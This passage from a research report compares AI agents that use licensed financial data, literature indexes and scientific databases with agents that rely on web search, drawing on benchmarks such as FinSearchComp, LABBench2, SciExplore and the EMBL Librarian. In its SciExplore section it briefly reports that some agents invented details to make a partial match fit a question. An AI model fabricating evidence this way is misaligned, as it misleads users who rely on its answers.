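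FORCE-Bench therefore gives little reason to think that Microsoft's agent finds public financial figures more accurately than the others. It more strongly suggests that a tight time limit can cancel much of the benefit of having a database. An agent may run out of time if it has to look up a customer, find the right table and fetch several records before it can answer.

### Comparisons by companies that sell search

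Companies that sell search and data to AI developers publish their own comparisons, and the winner is usually the company that ran or published the test. *You.com Finance Research API Outperforms Anthropic's Fable on FinSearchComp T3* (Shaw, 2026) is a typical case. Shaw is the product marketing lead of You.com, which sells a research service that draws on licensed financial data. He reports a study by an engineer, Navid Mehrdad, which he calls independent. The study used FinSearchComp's 84 complex questions about global markets.

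You.com's service answered 58% correctly, compared with 51% for Grok 4, 48% for GPT-5 Thinking, 37% for Claude Fable 5 and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human experts scored 51%. Shaw writes that models with ordinary web search were "roughly 20 points lower", but in his table the best two were 7 and 10 points lower. You.com's lead over Grok 4 is about six questions out of 84, which chance could easily produce. The scores for Grok 4 and GPT-5 Thinking also match, after rounding, the August 2025 scores published in FinSearchComp, so You.com's 2026 product may have been compared with year-old results.

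Shaw attributes the lead to licensed data and to the way the service organises its work. The study did not test the service without the licensed data, so it does not show that the data contributed. Mehrdad also added a layer that split each question into parts, fetched each value separately, redid the arithmetic and checked the result, which raised the score from 49 correct answers to 54. He found that on the questions the service missed, it had nearly always retrieved the right numbers but combined them wrongly, for instance by treating the end of a fiscal year as the end of a calendar year. This finding is more credible than the ranking because it is unfavourable to the product and because *FinRetrieval* found the same weakness.

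Valyu, another search company, tested its product against three rivals in October 2025. *Benchmarking Search APIs for AI Agents* (Ng and P) reports that agents using Valyu answered 73% of 120 finance questions correctly, against 67% with Parallel, 63% with Exa and 55% with Google. On 100 questions about economic statistics, agents scored 73% with Valyu and 52% with Parallel. Valyu's lead over Parallel on the finance questions is about seven questions and could be chance, but its lead on economic statistics is too large for that.

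Valyu's result may not reflect better search, because Valyu chose the questions. They cover sources such as company filings, World Bank indicators and US labour statistics, and could easily favour Valyu's own collection, even unintentionally. Valyu has published its code, so others can rerun the comparison, but using the same questions would only confirm the scores, not remove this bias. A fairer test would use questions from someone with no product in the comparison. Selvam and Ghosh ran such a test on general questions, with three other providers, and found no real difference in accuracy.

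### Licensed data in AI products

Several large data providers opened their collections to AI agents in 2026, through MCP or through partnerships with technology companies:

- In June, the credit rating company Moody's began a project with Amazon Web Services to deliver its data to clients, which Bowie (2026), in *AWS, Moody's latest play shows further proof of MCP's rise*, presents as a sign that the protocol is spreading on Wall Street.
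- In July, Google Cloud and the data provider FactSet announced plans to develop agents for portfolio operations, deal advice and corporate finance, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud Pursues Financial Markets in FactSet Alliance* (2026). By October, FactSet and Deutsche Bank were using Google's enterprise version of Gemini, as Graham (2026), in *Examining Google's jump into financial research with enterprise Gemini*, reports.
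- In September, Bloomberg (2026) launched an MCP service that connects its licensed data to its clients' own AI applications.
- In October, LSEG extended an agreement with the company DataBP so that customers' AI tools can request and evaluate its data, according to Bowie (2026), in *Firms get AI access to LSEG data via DataBP admin layer*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that LSEG, Daloopa and the private-markets data company PitchBook also supply data to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these announcements includes an accuracy measurement, so the case for licensed data rests on the tests above and three practical advantages.

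Structured financial data can come with provenance, a record of where each value came from. Daloopa links each value its analysts have checked to its cell in the original document, so a reader can go from an answer to the table behind it. The agent's calls also record the company, series and period it requested, so a checker who sees "2023FY" there can spot a period error that isn't visible in the final answer. Provenance has gaps, though. The 9% of Daloopa's database that Kim and Huang excluded consists of values that no person had verified or that have no source document.

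Errors in structured data are also easier to correct. Kim and Huang traced 22 of the 524 wrong answers to faults in Daloopa's own data, such as mislabelled series and mistranslated names. Once Daloopa fixes a series, every agent that queries it gets the right value, whereas an error that dozens of websites have copied can't be fixed in one place.

Customers of licensed data also have a contract with a named supplier, so they know whom to ask if a figure is wrong and can demand a correction. Users whose agent takes a figure from an anonymous finance portal have no such recourse. How much a supplier would owe for a costly error depends on the contract.

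Price is the most obvious drawback. Exchanges and data providers are charging for AI access to their data, but Raman Jones (2026) reports in *Data vendors are vagueposting about MCP prices* that none will say how much. This makes it hard for a firm to compare the cost of a licence with the cost of having an analyst check figures from the web. Someone who only needs NVIDIA's revenue can get it free from the company's release.

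An agent connected to a data provider may have access to only part of that provider's data. When Mansouri and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2026, LSEG's official MCP server concentrated on currencies and bonds, so they had to build their own for company accounts. LSEG also sells access to the text of company filings, but its standard licence doesn't include that text, so an agent with LSEG data may be unable to answer a question about a company's debt covenants or legal disputes.

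An agent that relies on a single data provider inherits that provider's labels, definitions and mistakes, and has no way to notice them. Comparing two AI products may not reveal the mistakes either, because providers such as LSEG and Daloopa supply both the large AI laboratories and smaller startups. Two products that agree on a figure may have read it from the same database field, so the company's own filing is a better check.

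## What scientific databases and literature indexes change

A financial database such as Daloopa's holds mostly figures, each with a company, a period and a unit. Scientific evidence has no common form and is spread across the prose of journal articles, the tables and data files attached to them, and public databases of genes, proteins, compounds and clinical trials. An agent with access to one of these sources may still be unable to answer a question that depends on another.

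### Papers, full text and measured facts

A literature index is a searchable catalogue of papers, usually with their abstracts. PubMed is the best known in medicine. Europe PMC, a free service hosted by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, includes 40.7 million PubMed abstracts and 1.2 million preprint records. An agent can use an index to find, for example, the trials that compared semaglutide with a placebo and read the main result of each.

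An agent needs a paper's full text to find a result that the abstract omits, such as how many patients stopped taking a drug because of nausea. Many papers are behind paywalls, and Europe PMC has fewer than a third as many full-text articles (11.9 million) as PubMed abstracts.

Databases of measured facts have a record for each gene, compound or trial. UniProt covers proteins, ChEMBL covers the biological activity of compounds, and ClinicalTrials.gov registers trials. An agent can look up a trial's planned enrolment or a protein's length in one of these without reading a paper, but it cannot learn from a single record whether semaglutide prevents heart attacks.

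### LABBench2

The broadest test of all three is *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,912 biology tasks. That total counts each of 201 questions about figures and tables three times. Most of the researchers work for Edison Scientific, which has its own literature agent. Specialists who held or were studying for doctorates wrote most of the literature questions, and they had to make sure that only one source contained the answer.

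The researchers ran each model without tools and then with its available tools, mainly web search and code execution. The models had no ready-made connections to scientific databases, so they had to reach them through public websites and interfaces. Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard gives the average scores as of March 2026.

| Model | No tools (%) | Tools and high reasoning effort (%) |
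|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5 | 47.1 |

The gains of 15 to 26 points come partly from the extra reasoning effort. The averages also include laboratory skills, such as designing DNA constructs, for which search matters less. Scores for the separate tasks are more informative here. The table gives the best result any of the five models achieved on each task.

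| What the agent must find or judge | Questions | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in a clinical trial record | 120 | 93.3 |
| A fact in a patent | 121 | 90.9 |
| Why a study is unsuitable evidence | 150 | 90.0 |
| A fact in the text of a research paper | 168 | 85.1 |
| A value in a paper's table | 100 | 70.0 |
| A record in a scientific database | 86 | 45.3 |
| A value in a paper's figure | 101 | 42.6 |
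| A fact in a paper's supplementary files | 125 | 36.8 |

Web search was enough for most questions about trials, patents and papers, which have public pages. The models did much worse when the answer was in a database, a figure or a supplementary file. Laurent and colleagues suspect supplementary files are hard for the models because they come in many formats, from PDFs to spreadsheets.

The best scores on questions about tables and figures were much lower when the models had to find the paper themselves. For tables, the best score was 95.0% when the researchers gave the models an image of the right table, 88.0% when they supplied the whole paper, and 70.0% when the models had to find the paper. The corresponding scores for figures were 66.3%, 64.4% and 42.6%.

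A partial rerun in June 2026 came close to the published figures. According to the *LABBench2* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped create, GPT-5.2 with tools scored 79.9% on the research-paper questions, against 81.5% in the original. The rerun left out nine questions that the judge model refused to grade. Even if all nine answers were wrong, the score would still be about 76%.

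Edison Scientific also compared its own literature agent with GPT-5.2 Pro on parts of the benchmark. The company reports that its agent scored highest in every category it tested and did particularly well on figures and tables, while GPT-5.2 Pro was strong on trials and patents. An outside comparison would be more convincing, since the company wrote the test. The models on the leaderboard are about a year old, and current ones probably score higher.

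### Judging why a study is unsuitable

The 150 questions on unsuitable evidence come from 100 published systematic reviews, which list the studies that the reviewers rejected and why. The model receives a research question and the identifier of a rejected study and must explain why the reviewers excluded it. The study might have enrolled the wrong patients or had no comparison group.

Scores on Edison Scientific's *SourceQuality* leaderboard range from 60.7% to 90.0%, with Gemini 3 Pro highest and the two Claude models lowest. More reasoning effort and a tool for running code did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5.2 fell from 79.3% to 72.0%, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 fell by four to five points, and the other two models improved.

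These scores overstate how well the models would screen studies on their own, because the question includes the fact that experts rejected the study. An agent writing an answer has to notice the problem unprompted. It also has to avoid rejecting good studies, which the task does not measure. In RAGCap-Bench, models rarely separated weak sources from good ones without error.

### Why databases are hard to use

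To choose the databases, Laurent and colleagues had a language model identify the data sources in 1,000 recent biology preprints, then added others their own scientists suggested. The 86 questions cover 43 sources. The models could answer hardly any of the questions from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% without tools and 5.8% in the rerun.

The best score with tools was 45.3%, which shows that agents often cannot get from a search engine to the right record. Laurent and colleagues point to complicated layouts, unfamiliar identifiers and several entries with similar names. Results on the benchmark's DNA and protein sequence tasks support this explanation. Some of these tasks come in versions that differ only in whether the model receives the sequence or must fetch it, and every model did very poorly when it had to fetch the sequence.

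Database tools raise an agent's score, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which several agents share a plan, search the literature and biological databases, and run code. On the same 86 questions, four language models averaged 3.13% alone and 27.60% inside the system, though the report's abstract gives 31.25%, which does not match its table. GPT-5.5 improved most, from 7.8% to 37.2%.

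This test doesn't separate the effect of database access from that of web search, since the models on their own had neither. The best result is below the 45.3% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved with general tools. The remaining failures had three main causes. Some runs timed out while downloading large files. In others, the agent could not reach a specialised resource or the right version of it, and declined to answer. In the rest, the agent retrieved the right data but then read the wrong field, used the wrong denominator or miscalculated. Agents querying Daloopa's database made the same kind of error when they picked the wrong series.

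### SciExplore

*SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests database searches that take several steps. Of its 103 tasks, 39 require an agent to find a record in one or more scientific databases, such as PubChem for chemicals or the Materials Project for materials. Specialists wrote each question by starting from the answer and describing items by their properties instead of their names or identifiers, so that an agent could not simply look them up. They discarded any question that a person with a search engine could solve within ten minutes.

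The table compares these tasks with 32 in which the agent had to identify a paper from a vague description.

| System | Database tasks correct (%) | Papers identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 18.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.1 with web search | 15.4 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with web search | 33.3 | 53.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 23.1 | 43.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 35.9 | 56.3 |
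| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.6 | 50.0 |

Web search made Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 much better at finding papers. On the 39 database questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered four more correctly with search and GPT-5.1 answered one fewer, a drop too small to mean anything. GPT-5.1 also averaged fewer than two searches per question. Tongyi DeepResearch, a small open model trained for long searches, did best.

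Tang, Fang and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' tendency to guess a compound or protein from memory and then search for confirmation, whereas a specialist would narrow down a database with filters. LiveBrowseComp found the same habit in general web search. Other agents gave up after a few attempts, or invented details to make a partial match fit the question. None of the systems had direct connections to the databases, so the benchmark shows that the open web is a poor way to reach these records, but not how much direct access would help.

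### EMBL's literature tool

Europe PMC's search takes keywords and returns whole papers. That suits a librarian better than an agent, which has to learn the query syntax and then read long documents to find one relevant passage. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), by researchers at EMBL and several universities, presents a tool that takes a question in plain language and returns short, citable extracts. It works in three stages:

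1. A language model turns the question into as many as seven searches. Several are necessary because papers use different names for the same thing, such as TP53 for a gene and p53 for its protein.
2. The tool runs the searches on Europe PMC, collects up to 50 papers from each, and ranks the paragraphs of every paper whose full text is available. For the rest it uses the abstract.
3. The language model reads the best paragraphs and selects the sentences that bear on the question.

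The clearest test used 91 questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. GPT-5.4 answered 17.6% correctly from memory, 70.3% with ordinary web search and 78.9% with the Librarian. With the Librarian, it attempted slightly more questions than with web search, and a larger share of its answers were correct.

Only the source of evidence changed, so this is a fair comparison of the two tools on these questions. But the researchers kept only questions whose source paper is available in full text in Europe PMC, so the answer was always available to the Librarian. The gap is also only about eight questions, which could be due to chance.

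The Librarian also improved the sourcing of longer answers. The researchers scored summaries on whether statements had adequate references and whether each reference was relevant and necessary. They report a gain of more than 16 points over earlier systems, but those systems ran on older or smaller models. The gain was 4 to 11 points over a system that used the same model with plain keyword search over a different collection of papers. In a test of 419 claims about protein and cell signalling, replacing the search component of an existing claim-checking system with the Librarian raised its agreement with experts from 75% to 80%.

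On four sets of tasks from LABBench2's predecessor, LAB-Bench, the results were mixed. The scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with Librarian | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with Librarian | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | 40.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 63.8 | 78.9 |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 52.8 | 51.9 | 69.4 | 73.1 | 79.0 |
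| Planning DNA cloning | 27.3 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 60.0 |
| Looking up facts in databases | 20.0 | 17.7 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

Database lookup was the only task on which neither model improved. GPT-4o's score fell by 2.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.3. The researchers explain that answering these questions requires the content of a particular record, which papers about the same gene or protein seldom contain.

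The two drops in score are weak evidence that retrieved literature does harm. The scores without the Librarian come from the full benchmark, while those with it come from the roughly 80% of questions that are public, so a difference of one or two points may come from the different sets of questions. With the Librarian, GPT-4o also answered fewer of the database questions (33% instead of 47%), but its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43% to 54%. Someone relying on the answers might prefer that, even though the overall score is lower.

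### Early results from genetics databases

Researchers have studied direct access to databases of facts for longer in genetics. In 2023 Jin, Yang and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine published *GeneGPT*, which used a prompt with instructions and worked examples to let Codex, an early OpenAI model, query the library's genetics databases. When the model wrote a database request, software paused it, ran the request and inserted the result into the text. On eight groups of questions from the benchmark GeneTuring, such as finding a gene's official name or its chromosome, GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which searched the web, averaged 0.44.

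The two systems ran on different models, so database access alone does not explain the gap. A larger version of GeneTuring, published in 2025 with 1,600 questions, allowed a closer comparison by testing GPT-4o in several forms. GPT-4o connected to the same genetics databases did best overall, while GPT-4o with web access and the older GeneGPT were each better on different kinds of question.

More recent tools extend this approach to other fields through MCP. The developers of BioContextAI, a community registry of MCP connections, report that these connections can produce better answers than web search, according to the EMBL researchers.

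### Who decides what the agent can see

An agent connected to a literature index can read only what the index covers. The Librarian, for example, can't read paywalled papers that Europe PMC lacks, and it ignores figures and supplementary files. Its answer may therefore rest on an abstract that omits a warning given in the full paper, and readers may not be able to tell this from the answer.

Publishers and software companies decide much of the rest by choosing which papers to license and how to rank them. Silverchair, which runs websites for scholarly publishers, thinks control over these choices gets too little attention. It considers libraries well placed to host these connections because they already have subscriptions and relationships with publishers, but notes that the early demand is coming from companies. Silverchair also reports that AI chat tools cannot reliably tell peer-reviewed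 articles from preprints or account for retractions, which fits the evidence that models rarely recognise retracted papers from memory.

The agent itself makes the final choice of which index to search. In *Who Decides What the AI Sees?*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2026) describes connecting a language model to several academic search services, including scite, Consensus and Wiley's Scholar Gateway, and to Primo, a catalogue search that many university libraries use. When he repeated the same prompt, the model sometimes chose scite, sometimes Consensus and occasionally both. It consistently ignored Primo, even when Primo was the most logical choice.

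Tay gives no counts, and he wrote the Primo connection himself with AI help, so the model may have skipped it because of how he described it. His experience still matches the test on cryptocurrency questions, where agents with the right database often searched Google instead. For libraries, this is a change from Primo's own AI assistant, which runs a fixed sequence of searches, so the library knows which collection it draws on. A general agent picks a source each time, so two readers with the same subscriptions can get answers from different collections.

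### A curated index or the open web

A curated index keeps out most of the planted articles and marketing pages that mislead agents on the open web. Each result also has a journal, date and identifier that a reader can check. The index can still contain weak studies, preprints and retracted papers. The open web has far more material, including trial registries, patents and free copies of paywalled papers, but the agent must judge the reliability of every page.

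The Librarian's results allow a rough estimate of how complete an index must be before an agent should rely on it alone. Let *s* be the share of questions whose source paper is in the index. Suppose the agent scores 78.9% on those questions and falls back on memory, at 17.6%, for the others. It matches web search at 70.3% when:

78.9*s* + 17.6(1 − *s*) = 70.3, which gives *s* = 86%

Below that threshold, the agent would do better with the web alone. The true threshold is probably lower, because web search also fails on many paywalled papers. An agent with both tools could avoid choosing between them if it searched the web when the index returned nothing useful.

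### How the evidence compares with finance

The case for direct access is stronger in finance. In FinRetrieval, a database added about 20 points even for agents that could open web pages. In the nearest equivalent in science, the Librarian's test, the gain was 8.6 points on a much smaller set of questions. Both tests probably overstate the benefit, because each collection contained the answer to every question.

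Part of the difference is how much the open web already provides. At best, agents with ordinary search found the right fact in clinical trials, patents and research papers 85% to 93% of the time, so a literature index has less to add. Agents need the most help with scientific databases. FinRetrieval's agents learned three tools for one database, while the LABBench2 questions cover 43 sources with different layouts and identifiers, so connecting an agent to one of them solves only a few questions.

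None of the studies of database questions (LABBench2, SciExplore and Bioinfoysis) compared a model using only web search with the same model using web search and direct database connections. The genetics results suggest that these connections would help, but those results cover only one field. There is even less evidence for questions about whether a treatment works. SciConBench let its agents search both research papers and the web but did not test the two separately.
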